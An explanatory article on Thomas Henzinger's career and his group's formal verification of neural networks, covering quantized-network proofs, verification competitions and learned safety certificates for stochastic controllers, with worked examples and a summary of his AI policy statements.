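# Thomas Henzinger on Formal Verification of Neural Networks and Learned Systems

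## Who is Thomas Henzinger, and what does it mean to verify a learned system?

Thomas A. Henzinger (born 1962) is an Austrian computer scientist and a professor at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) in Klosterneuburg, near Vienna. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every allowed input or run. For most of his career, he worked on verifying conventional programs and the machines they control. His group now also applies these methods to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer.

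Henzinger studied in Linz and at the University of Delaware, and took his doctorate at Stanford in 1991 under Zohar Manna, a pioneer of the mathematical study of program correctness. According to ISTA's *Henzinger_Thomas Group*, he then held a postdoctoral position in Grenoble and worked at Cornell from 1992 to 1995 and at Berkeley from 1996 to 2004. During this period he was also a director at the Max Planck Institute for Computer Science in Saarbrücken. From 2004 to 2009 he was a professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The Royal Society gave him its Milner Award in 2015 and, according to its *Professor Thomas Henzinger ForMemRS*, elected him to its fellowship in 2024. The award citation names his work on reactive computer systems (which constantly respond to their surroundings), real-time systems (which must meet deadlines) and hybrid systems (which combine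 software with a physical process).

Henzinger was ISTA's founding president from 2009 to 2022. Martin Hetzer succeeded him in January 2023, as the Austrian news agency APA reported in News.at's *Hetzer bleibt bis Ende 2030 Präsident des ISTA in Klosterneuburg* (2026). Two outdated pages still list Henzinger as president: his biographical sketch at the US National Academy of Sciences and *Thomas A. Henzinger*, a speaker page from the European software conference ETAPS. Henzinger remains a professor at ISTA, where his group lists "Trustworthy AI" among its current projects.

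### HyTech and software that acts on the physical world

Henzinger's ISTA biography credits him with HyTech, the first model checker for mixed discrete-continuous systems. A model checker is a program that takes a mathematical model of a system and a specification, which is the requirement to be proved, stated mathematically. It explores the states the model can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. In a mixed discrete-continuous system, software controls something physical. The software jumps from one state to the next, while temperature, speed or position changes smoothly in between.

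Errors in such software can be hard to predict from its size or appearance. Henzinger ran a €1.5 million research project from 2014 to 2021, and its abstract, published by the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), compares programs with bridges. A well-designed bridge can lose one rivet without collapsing, but changing one letter in a program can crash a computer. The abstract attributes this difference to the discrete nature of software and cites cars and pacemakers as examples of where it matters.

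A thermostat shows what a proof about a hybrid system looks like. Suppose a room warms by 1 to 2 degrees per minute with the heater on, and cools by at most 1 degree per minute with it off. The software reads the temperature once a minute. It switches the heater off at 21 degrees or more, switches it on at 19 or less, and changes nothing in between. The room starts at 20 degrees. The specification is that the temperature always stays between 18 and 23.

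If the heater is on after a reading, that reading was below 21, so one minute later the room is below 23. If the heater is off, the reading was above 19, so one minute later the room is above 18. The same argument applies at every later reading. The proof covers whole ranges of temperatures and rates at once, whereas a simulation tries one warming rate at a time, out of infinitely many, and stops after a finite number of minutes. A model checker for hybrid systems automates this kind of reasoning for models with too many modes and variables to work through by hand.

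### The input-output problem for a neural network

A neural network could replace the thermostat's three rules. In its simplest form, a network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, often max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The weights are set by training, not chosen one by one, and an engineer can learn very little about what the network will do by reading them.

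The basic verification problem has two parts, a condition A on inputs and a condition B on outputs. The claim to prove is:

for every input x, if A(x) holds, then B(f(x)) holds.

The standard example is image robustness, which starts with a photograph x₀ that the network labels correctly and a small number ε. Condition A admits every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x₀ by at most ε. Condition B requires the original label to still score higher than every other label. A proof shows that changing any combination of pixels by up to ε each cannot change the label.

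Testing cannot provide this because there are too many images. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each may go up one grey level, go down one, or stay the same, condition A admits up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. A tester who draws a million of them at random and finds no error can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million of the admitted images fail. But more than 10³⁶⁸ images could still fail. An attacker who knows the weights does not have to draw at random, because they can compute which pixel changes push the score in the wrong direction.

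A verifier looks for an input that satisfies A but whose output violates B. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample, an image that a person would take for the original but the network labels as something else. If it can show that none exists, the claim holds for all 10³⁷⁴ images.

For the thermostat, it is enough to prove that the network outputs "off" for every reading of at least 21 and below 23, and "on" for every reading above 18 and up to 19. Between 19 and 21 either output is safe, because the room can't leave the permitted range within one minute. Together with the earlier argument about the room, this proof guarantees that the whole loop of network, heater and air keeps the temperature in the permitted range, however long it runs.

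This is why HyTech's subject leads naturally to learned controllers. Only the software half of the problem is new. The physical half stays the same, as does the need to reason about ranges of states over unlimited time. The 2014–2021 project covered both subjects. In the project's final report, FWF lists extracting hybrid models from measured data alongside learning small, biologically inspired networks for control and supervising neural networks during use.

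The thermostat is an easy case because it has one input and an engineer can define a good answer in one line. A camera-based controller has many thousands of inputs, and no one has a formula that picks out exactly the images in which a pedestrian is standing in the road. Robustness verification avoids the need for such a formula by checking only images very similar to one chosen photograph. The resulting proof does not extend to the next photograph or to the same street in fog, and it does not establish that the original label was right.

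### What a proof covers, and when the checking happens

A formal verification result holds only relative to a specification. For a network used once per image, the specification is a pair of conditions like A and B. For a system that keeps running, the specification concerns whole sequences of events, such as "the temperature never leaves this range" or "every request eventually gets an answer". A system can fully satisfy its specification and still do harm if the specification leaves something out.

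A sound verification method never declares an incorrect system correct, but it may fail to confirm that a correct system is correct. For example, a toy network might compute max(0, x) in two separate neurons and subtract one result from the other, so that the output is always 0. The specification might require the output to stay below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. A quick method tracks only the range of each neuron. Both neurons range from 0 to 1, so the method places their difference between −1 and 1 and cannot confirm the requirement, even though the network meets it. This range is too wide because the method ignores the fact that the two neurons always have the same value. The method is still sound because the range it computes includes every possible output. Much of the technical work in verifying networks goes into narrowing such ranges while keeping the method sound and its running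 time practical.

A verifier is a program, so a bug can make its results wrong even when the soundness argument behind it is correct. One remedy is to have a system produce evidence that a separate, simpler program can check. This is the idea behind "Certificates in AI: Learn but Verify", a 2026 essay by Clark Barrett, Henzinger and Sanjit Seshia, which ISTA's *Tom Henzinger Group* lists among its publications.

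The thermostat proof is an example of static verification, which takes place before deployment and covers all the system's possible behaviours. Its guarantee depends on a model that may be wrong. The proof assumed that the room cools by at most 1 degree per minute, so if someone opens a window in January and the room cools faster, the guarantee no longer holds. Learned systems are also hard to verify because of their size. The verifier has to account for every neuron, and each one can double the number of cases, since max(0, z) equals z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative.

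Runtime verification checks a specification on the current run as it happens. A monitor, a program that observes the running system and reports whether it meets the specification, would detect the open window as soon as the reading fell to 18. It needs no model of the room and no access to the inside of the network. However, it covers only the current run, and a simple alarm at 18 degrees sounds when the room has already left the permitted range. Some requirements also can't be checked by simple observation. Robustness concerns all the neighbours of an image, so the label the network gave to that one image isn't enough to establish it. Henzinger spent most of his career on static methods, but by the time of Bettina Könighofer's interview *From Static to Runtime Verification* (2023), he had moved his main focus to runtime ones.

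### Public statements on AI

Henzinger's non-technical statements on AI come mostly from his role as chair of FORWIT, the council that advises the Austrian government on research, science and innovation. On 7 October 2024, he and Horst Bischof, chair of Austria's AI Advisory Board, signed FORWIT's *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024), a two-page joint recommendation to the next federal government. They described AI as the transformative technology of the decade and noted that none of the leading companies is European. They wrote that opportunities should be emphasized and risks addressed accordingly.

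Most of the two chairs' seven measures concern capacity. They asked for a new national AI strategy that takes account of large language models, a state secretariat for digitalisation, and an independent competence centre with its own hardware. They also wanted Austria to play a key role from the start if Europe decides to build a "CERN for AI". To address risk, they recommended differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single person from a data set, and measures to protect public trust in institutions against hybrid threats. They added that AI will be central both to dealing with such problems and to misuse.

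Henzinger has made one statement on regulation in his own name. In the press release for FORWIT's recommendation, *AI: What the next Government must do*, he asked that member states implement the EU's AI Act uniformly and in a targeted way, "without excessive restrictions". The Act was already in force by then, and his remark is about how national governments apply it, so it is weak evidence of his view of the Act itself. He also called Europe's small part in developing AI an alarm signal. The often-heard line about treating opportunities on an equal footing with risks appears in the same release, but it is Bischof's.

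Neither text mentions formal verification or proposes requiring developers to prove anything about their systems. The two chairs were referring to the public's trust in technology and institutions, which is different from the technical guarantees that Henzinger's group pursues.

His later statements for the council take a similar position. In FORWIT's *AI Factory Austria*, he and Bischof welcomed the founding of a national AI Factory, a centre offering AI infrastructure and support. In FORWIT's *FZO 2025*, he called its services essential for Austrian competitiveness. Since September 2025 he has chaired a working group that, according to FORWIT's *AI Agenda Austria*, aims to promote AI through exchange between science, administration, business and politics. He also sits on the Scientific Council of the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research; the ERC's *Tom Henzinger*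 gives his first term as January 2023 to December 2026. He kept to technical subjects in the interview with Könighofer and in his ETAPS lecture on learned controllers.

Many computer scientists with ties to Vienna have taken a more regulatory approach through the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), which demands effective rules for algorithms and says that decisions affecting human rights must be left to people. Henzinger is not among its authors. Whether he signed it is unclear, since the initiative's *Supporters* page shows only the latest ten of 1,269 individual names. His name is not on the published lists for two later appeals, the initiative's *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) and the open letter on enforcing EU digital law in *Digital Humanism presented the Open Letter on Wednesday 16 July 2025* (2025), though people may have many reasons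 for not signing. None of Henzinger's statements described here deals with catastrophic risk from AI, so they are no basis for attributing a position on it to him.

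## Can a neural network be proved correct as it runs on low-precision hardware?

The input-output problem described above treats a neural network as a function on real numbers. A chip computes a slightly different function because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits and has to round. Engineers often widen this difference through quantization, which means storing a network's weights and intermediate values as integers of a few bits, because integer arithmetic saves time, memory and energy. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, give the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a chip for running 8-bit networks. A useful proof about such a network has to include every rounding step.

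### Rounding inside one neuron

A quantized neuron works in three steps. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then divides by a power of two and rounds down, which hardware does by shifting the binary digits k places to the right:

r = ⌊s / 2ᵏ⌋

Finally, it clips the result to the range that N bits can hold:

y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, r))

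A neuron with inputs 4 and 5, weights 3 and 6, and a bias of 1 computes the sum 12 + 30 + 1 = 43. With k = 3, it divides the sum by 8, gets 5.375 and rounds down to 5. If the output has four bits, only values below 0 or above 15 are clipped, so the result stays 5. The specification "the output is above 5.2" therefore holds in real arithmetic but fails on the device, and the reverse is true of "the output is at most 5.2". In a full network, the next layer multiplies the rounding error of 0.375 by its weights and rounds again.

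In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Mirco Giacobbe, Henzinger and Mathias Lechner built a small network that satisfies or violates its specification depending on the precision, and they observed the same discrepancy in networks found in practice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add a detail of that result in *QVIP*, which is that when engineers quantize a network after training, neither robustness nor the lack of it is monotonic in the number of bits. A network could be robust at 6 bits, vulnerable at 7 and robust again at 8, so an engineer who verifies one version can't assume that a more precise one is at least as safe.

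Ordinary floating-point arithmetic has the same problem on a smaller scale. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that violate a specification on one machine but not on another, because the machines round differently. The organizers had not seen this in earlier years. They published two sets of results, one strict and one with a tolerance of one millionth.

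### How hard is the exact problem?

In 2020, verifiers for quantized networks handled much smaller networks than verifiers for idealized ones. Henzinger and his colleagues asked whether the tools were immature or the problem was harder. For idealized networks with linear specifications, the search for a violating input was already known to be NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP quickly, even if finding one may take very long. Henzinger and his colleagues proved that the problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Complexity theorists generally believe that some of those problems are well beyond NP, which would make verification harder for quantized networks than for idealized ones.

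The proof turns quantified Boolean formulas into networks. One such formula is "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that differs from it", where both are 0 or 1. It is true, since x₂ can always take the opposite value. The construction packs all the cases into the bits of one number. One part of the network outputs the constant 01, which lists the values of x₁ in the two cases. Another part passes on a free two-bit input, which lists the value chosen for x₂ in each case. The specification requires the two outputs to agree in at least one bit. The input 10 violates it, and this input also encodes the strategy that makes the formula true, which is to choose 1 when x₁ is 0 and 0 when x₁ is 1. A method that decides whether such networks meet their specifications can therefore also decide whether the formulas are true.

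A formula with m "for every" variables has 2ᵐ cases, so the network needs numbers 2ᵐ bits wide. The written problem stays short only because the width is written in binary, where a width of about a billion bits takes 31 digits.

No real chip has neurons like that, which limits the theorem's relevance to practice. At a fixed width of 8 bits, a 784-pixel image is 6,272 bits long. A computer can guess those bits, run the network once and check the output, so finding a violating input is in NP, as it is for idealized networks. The proof also needs specifications that combine long numbers bit by bit. The authors acknowledge that this logic is more expressive than the linear inequalities most specifications use. They present the theorem as a partial explanation of the gap between the tools, but it does not apply to the 8-bit networks people deploy.

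The paper also gives a more practical explanation. The function max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, which suit the linear programming that fast methods for idealized networks rely on. Rounding turns the function into a staircase that can have 256 flat steps with an 8-bit output, which makes linear programming very inefficient.

### Shrinking the formula

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic or bit operations can be made true, and it can handle the staircase exactly. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner wrote the whole network as one formula over bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. The formula combines the equations of every neuron, the condition on the inputs and the negation of the condition on the outputs. Any values that make it true contain a counterexample, and if there are none, the specification holds for the integer network. These formulas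 are slow to solve, so Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić looked for ways to simplify them before the solver starts.

They begin with interval analysis, the quick method shown earlier on a toy network, which tracks only the range of each neuron's values and computes each layer's ranges from those of the previous layer. If each input in the example may change by up to 1, x₁ lies between 3 and 5 and x₂ between 4 and 6. The sum then lies between 34 and 52, and the output is 4, 5 or 6.

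The ranges make two simplifications possible. The first removes dead branches. Clipping normally forces the solver to consider whether a value is too low, too high or in between. If the value lies between 4 and 6 and the limits are 0 and 15, clipping never changes it and the formula can omit that step. If the whole range is negative, the output is always 0. (The paper's printed rule for omitting the step has the lower and upper bounds swapped, which looks like a misprint.)

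The second simplification saves bits. Adding 64 products of 8-bit numbers can require 2·8 + log₂ 64 + 1 = 23 bits, and the earlier encoding always reserved that many. If the analysis shows that the sum stays between −1000 and 1000, 11 bits are enough.

A third simplification reuses multiplications and does not need the ranges. If a neuron with output x feeds two others with weights 3 and 6, the solver can compute 3x once and shift it one binary place to get 6x. Such coincidences are common in quantized networks because each weight has few possible values. In an 8-bit network, two evenly distributed weights are equal about 0.4% of the time.

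The experiments used a network with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit arithmetic. It classified small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The specification was robustness, and the attack radius is the largest change allowed to each pixel. The table gives the share of images for which each method found a proof or a counterexample in time. Both methods use the same solver, CaDiCaL.

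| Attack radius | MNIST, 2020 encoding | MNIST, simplified | Fashion-MNIST, 2020 encoding | Fashion-MNIST, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 50.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 7.8% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 2.3% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 0% | 40.9% |

The median runtime on MNIST fell from 2,798 to 5 (apparently in seconds), a speed-up of about 560 times. The abstract's "up to three orders of magnitude" fits only the comparison with an older solver, Lingeling, whose median was 8,803. Mean runtimes fell by much less, from 3,931 to 90 with the same solver, because a few images still took a long time. All these figures leave out the cases that timed out, so the old method's times come mostly from the easiest images. The counts in the table are therefore more reliable evidence of progress.

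The authors also switched off one technique at a time. With all of them on, the method solved 318 of 391 MNIST cases. It solved 315 without bit saving and 316 without reuse of multiplications, but only 88 without dead-branch removal and 107 without interval analysis. The last two results are below the 115 cases that the old encoding solved, so bit saving and reuse of multiplications may do harm on their own. The authors suspect that these two techniques create extra links between variables, which hinder the quick search that the solver tries first.

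Changing the type of solver helped even more. Zhang and colleagues describe the staircases with integer linear constraints, using at most four times as many constraints as neurons, and pass them to a commercial optimizer. They report that their method, QVIP, is two orders of magnitude faster than that of Henzinger and colleagues and handles attack radii of up to 30. This is further evidence that the gap of 2020 came partly from the tools. However, their networks were about the same size, with 858 to 894 neurons, most of them input pixels. The network in the table has 890 by the same count.

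SMT encodings remain in use, and small choices in them still affect solver speed. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes a bit-vector encoding in which negative numbers slowed the solver significantly. The paper rearranges each sum so that every multiplication uses non-negative numbers and a single subtraction comes at the end.

### Networks made to be verified

Another approach is to change the network. Lechner, Žikelić, Henzinger and colleagues (2022) use interval analysis during training in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*. They track a midpoint and a radius for each input range. In the running example, the midpoints are 4 and 5 and both radii are 1. The weighted sum has midpoint 43 and radius 3 + 6 = 9, which again gives 34 to 52. A network is robust at an image if the lowest possible score of the correct label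 exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. Training adjusts the weights to widen the margin between these scores, which makes the network's ranges narrower.

Rounding interferes with training because training relies on gradients, and the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Henzinger and his coauthors round when they compute the bounds but ignore the rounding when they compute how to adjust the weights, a common method called the straight-through estimator. They also built a verifier that runs entirely on graphics processors and always ends with a proof or a counterexample. This is possible because a quantized network has finitely many inputs, so repeatedly splitting a range eventually produces single inputs, for which the computed output is exact. They report better results than earlier methods for robust quantized networks, but say that low precision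 makes this kind of training difficult.

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), again including Henzinger, replace weighted sums with logic gates. Each node takes two bits and outputs one, using one of the 16 possible Boolean functions, such as AND or XOR. The connections between nodes are random and stay fixed. During training each gate is a mixture of all 16 functions, and afterwards it keeps only one. Numerical inputs are turned into bits by comparing them with a series of thresholds. For example, with thresholds at 20, 30, 40 and 50, an age of 35 becomes 1100. Each class has its own block of output bits. The network picks the class with the most 1s, and its confidence is that class's share of all the 1s.

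Such a network has no rounding to model. It translates directly into a formula for a SAT solver, which works like an SMT solver but handles only true-or-false variables. The group used this to prove statements about all pairs of inputs. One of them is global fairness:

for all x and x′ that differ only in a sensitive attribute, if the confidence for x is above κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

The solver receives two copies of the network and searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. If κ is 0.8, a proof means that changing a person's ethnicity, for example, never changes a decision made with more than 80% confidence. The proof covers every possible applicant, whereas each robustness proof above covers only the images close to one given image.

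The group looked for the lowest κ it could prove on five sets of tabular data about credit, income, law school and criminal justice. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. Within a limit of eight hours, the solver succeeded on all of them except the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, nearly all of which timed out. German Credit has the most features of the five data sets, though only 16. Some of the robustness proofs are empty. On one income data set with larger permitted changes, no input reaches the confidence threshold, so the rule never applies. The claim in the paper's title is plausible, but the group did not compare its method directly with a rival, because it could not reproduce the runtimes of the closest one.

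The same kind of design can also control machines. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, an ICML 2026 paper, Kresse and Lampert (2025) use small lookup tables with six input bits instead of two-input gates. Henzinger is not an author. Their controllers match standard networks on four of five simulated robot tasks. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, their median score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for the standard networks, and a version 16 times as wide reached about 10,300. On a small programmable chip, one decision takes two or three clock cycles. Kresse and Lampert prove no property of these controllers and only mention that related networks look promising for verification. The humanoid robot's controller compares each of 376 measurements with 63 thresholds, which gives 23,688 input bits, so a proof would be a much larger task than the ones on tabular data. It would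 also have to cover the robot's motion over time.

### How large are the networks?

Tools can prove properties of much larger networks when those networks are idealized. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 21 problems on a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters. Only five input numbers could vary in those problems, which makes it practical to split the input range into small pieces. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its inclusion does not mean that the tools could verify it.

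Verification tools reach their limits sooner on networks with many inputs. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 129 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each, proving 100 and finding counterexamples for 29. Another tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs and no counterexamples on the same cases, so at least 19 of its proofs conflict with α,β-CROWN's counterexamples. This may be because NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026, so these figures may no longer be the best.

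Current frontier models are far larger. Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish their size, but Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, already had about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 19 million times as many as the 6-bit network that Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić verified. The transformer architecture of language models is a further obstacle. The two networks in the competition's dedicated vision transformer benchmark had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers had shrunk them to make verification easier. Some of the image generators also use a vision transformer, but with only five varying inputs.

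The competition includes one problem set about chatbots. One of its two tasks is to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then labels each list. The tools verify only this classifier. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases in the set, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for the other 647.

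## Why does Henzinger want learned systems to produce certificates?

The proofs described so far come from a verifier that an engineer runs on a finished network. Henzinger also supports having the learned system supply the evidence itself. In *Certificates in AI*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026) call this approach certifiable machine learning and the checkable evidence a certificate.

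For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given the answer 83 and 97 can multiply them to check it. It doesn't matter whether the answer came from a careful program, a buggy one or a lucky guess. Giacobbe, Henzinger's co-author on quantized networks, bases the use of machine learning in verification on the same observation in the talk *Neural certificates* (2025), where the
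 argument is that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. A neural network can be good at guessing answers even though it is a poor source of guarantees, and a wrong guess does no harm if the checker rejects it.

For Henzinger, the main application is control. Henzinger (2023) notes in the abstract of a conference talk, *From Formal Methods for Continuous Systems to the Safety of Neural Network*, that proofs about physical systems have long relied on functions that assign a number to every state. Neural networks represent such functions well, so he proposes training the controller and its certificate together, which leaves less for the verifier to do. He names robots and autopilots as the systems that could benefit. He put the idea into practice in papers with Đorđe Žikelić, then a researcher at ISTA, and thanks him in the 2026 essay for discussions of certifiable machine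 learning.

### A certificate for random disturbances

The thermostat proof covered one minute and then applied the same argument to every later minute. This worked because there was a limit to how fast the room could warm or cool. A drone in gusty wind has no such limit. A long enough series of bad gusts might push it almost anywhere, so an engineer can only prove that this is unlikely. Guarantees about single steps are not enough, because the risks add up over many steps. If each step is safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance of 1,000 safe steps in a row is about 37%.

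Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, found a way to cover an unlimited number of steps. They train two networks. One is the controller, which reads the system's state x, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action. The other, V, assigns a number to each state and serves as the certificate. The specification is that the system reaches a target region without entering an unsafe region on the way, with probability at least p. V proves this if it meets four conditions:

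- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V(x) is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V one step later is at most V(x) − ε, where ε is a fixed positive number.

A supermartingale is a quantity in a random process whose expected next value is never above its present value, which is why V is called a reach-avoid supermartingale.

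If p is 0.95, the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 20. V then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most 1 euro, can't go into debt, plays a game in which players lose money on average, and stops on reaching 20 euros. Let q be the probability of reaching 20 euros. The gambler's average final holdings are at least 20q, but they can't exceed 1, because the game never favours the player. So q is at most 1/20, or 5%.

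The gambler also loses at least ε per round on average, so the expected number of rounds is at most 1/ε and the game can't go on forever. This means that, with probability 1, the system reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 20. The second outcome has a probability of at most 5%. Since V is at least 20 in every unsafe state, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 95%.

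Each of the four conditions covers at most one step of the system. The theorem derives a guarantee about runs of any length from them, so the verifier never has to follow the system through time. Many older methods instead divide the states into finitely many blocks and follow the system from block to block. Their approximation error grows with each step, so they need more blocks for longer runs.

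### A worked example

Suppose the state is a single number x, and the controller halves it at every step while a disturbance adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal chance:

next x = 0.5x ± 0.1

The system starts between −1 and 1. The target is every x between −0.4 and 0.4, and states 20 or more from zero are unsafe. A simple candidate for the certificate is V(x) = |x|.

V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least 20 in the unsafe states. Outside the target, |x| is above 0.4, so the disturbance is too small to change the sign of x, and its two possible values cancel out on average. The expected next value of V is therefore 0.5|x|, a drop of more than 0.2, so the fourth condition holds with ε = 0.2. This proves that the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 95%.

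The true probability is 1. From x = 1 the next value is at most 0.6, and the one after that is at most 0.4, so the system always arrives within two steps. The bound is sound but loose. The time estimate is also loose, since 1/ε gives an upper bound of five steps on average, while the system needs an average of 1.5 steps when it starts from 1.

A different certificate for the same system gives a better bound. With V(x) = x², the starting value is still at most 1, but the value in the unsafe states is at least 400. The expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.01, so V is expected to fall by at least 0.11 outside the target. The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/400, or 99.75%. A good V is harder to derive from the equations for a pendulum or a drone, so the authors train a network to find one. No V of this kind can prove a probability of exactly 1 when there are unsafe states, because the threshold would have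 to be infinite.

### The learner-verifier loop

Training begins with the controller alone, using a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards it for reaching the target and penalizes it for entering the unsafe region. This usually produces a reasonable controller but no proof. The learner then trains both networks together on a stored set of states, with a penalty for each state at which V breaks one of the conditions. It estimates the expected next value of V by averaging over random samples of the disturbance. An estimate is enough because the verifier doesn't rely on the learner's intermediate calculations.

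The verifier has to establish the conditions for infinitely many states. It lays a grid over them and checks the fourth condition only at the grid points, but more strictly than the definition requires. The extra strictness depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If no state is further than τ from a grid point, the expected fall at each point has to exceed τ·K, where

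K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system's dynamics and the controller. This margin covers everything that could change between a grid point and the states around it.

In the worked example with V = |x|, the controller is already part of the equation, so L_π can be set to 0. L_V is 1 and L_f is 0.5, so K is 1.5. With grid points 0.4 apart, every state is within 0.2 of a grid point, and the margin is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The check fails at x = 0.4, where V falls by only 0.2, even though V is a valid certificate. With grid points 0.1 apart, the margin shrinks to 0.075 and the check succeeds.

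For the starting and unsafe states, the verifier uses interval analysis, the range-tracking method described earlier, to bound V over each whole grid cell. It bounds the expected next value of V in a similar way, by splitting the possible disturbances into small ranges and weighting the highest value of V in each range by that range's probability. The function in V's last layer prevents negative values, so the first condition needs no check.

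If a check fails, the verifier adds the offending states to the learner's stored set, the learner retrains both networks, and the verifier uses a finer grid. The loop ends with a proof or a timeout. A timeout means only that the loop found no certificate, not that the controller is unsafe. The learner also penalizes networks with large Lipschitz constants, since a smaller K allows a coarser grid. This resembles the robust training of quantized networks, which also trains a network so that a verifier can handle it.

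The grid is the main obstacle to using the method on larger systems. With 100 cells per dimension, a system with two state variables has 10,000 cells. A drone's position and velocity alone require six variables, and so a trillion cells. A verifier that checked a million cells per second would need more than eleven days for one pass, and the loop may need several passes. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, acknowledge this exponential growth and suggest using finer cells only where they are needed. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically*, respond to the same problem by checking certificates while the system runs.

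Giacobbe's observation therefore applies only in part. Checking V is easier than reasoning about every possible run, but much harder than multiplying 83 by 97. The checker in this loop is a substantial program, so it could still have bugs.

### What the experiments proved

Lechner and colleagues introduced the loop for a simpler specification, stability, which means that the system returns to a safe region from any state and stays there. Their example is a self-driving car that has left its lane and has to return to it. They assume that the system never leaves the region once inside, so they only need to prove that it gets there with probability 1. Their V only has to be non-negative and to fall by at least ε on average everywhere outside the region. As in the gambling example, dividing the starting value of V by ε gives an upper limit on the average time to reach the region. Guarantees about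 time matter in practice because a car that eventually slows to the speed limit may do so too late.

They tested the method on two simulated systems with two state variables each. One is a simple linear system with limits on the control action. The other is an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must balance upright, with random noise added to its angle and speed. The controllers had two layers of 128 neurons and the certificates had one. The loop found a valid certificate for the pendulum in two rounds and for the linear system in four. The linear system needed a mesh of 0.002, or roughly 100,000 grid points in a region one unit across.

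Žikelić and Lechner's team tested the reach-avoid method on the same two systems and on a task in which an agent must steer between two obstacles. The table shows the highest probability they could prove for each. For the first column, the learner ignored safety while training V, and the team then worked out what the finished V implied about the unsafe states. For the second, the learner trained V for both reaching the target and avoiding the unsafe states. The third column shows attempts to repair controllers that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training.

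| System | Safety considered afterwards | Both goals at once | Repair of a weak controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | no proof |
| Collision avoidance | no proof | 90.4% | 80.9% |

The comparison gives good reason to train V with the unsafe region in mind. On the pendulum, doing so lowers the guaranteed limit on failure from 52.1% to 7.9%. The loop found no certificate for any of the three weak controllers when it had to leave them unchanged, but it succeeded on two once it could also adjust the controller. The pendulum result shows that the loop still needs a decent controller to start from. Oddly, the best figure for the linear system comes from the weaker starting point, so differences of a few percentage points may depend on the particular training run.

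These results are weak evidence about autopilots. A certificate for 90.4% leaves open a failure rate of nearly one in ten. The real rate may be far lower, as in the worked example, but the proof doesn't establish that. The tasks are also easy. The pendulum starts within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of upright and only has to come within 0.2 radians. The linear system's starting region touches the target.

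Longer tasks need stronger guarantees for each part. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) breaks a complicated specification into a graph of reach-avoid tasks. Each node is a region of states, and each connection is a task with its own controller and certificate. An instruction such as "go to the first room, then to either the second or the third, and avoid the obstacles" becomes a set of routes through the graph, and the method trains controllers only for the connections it needs.

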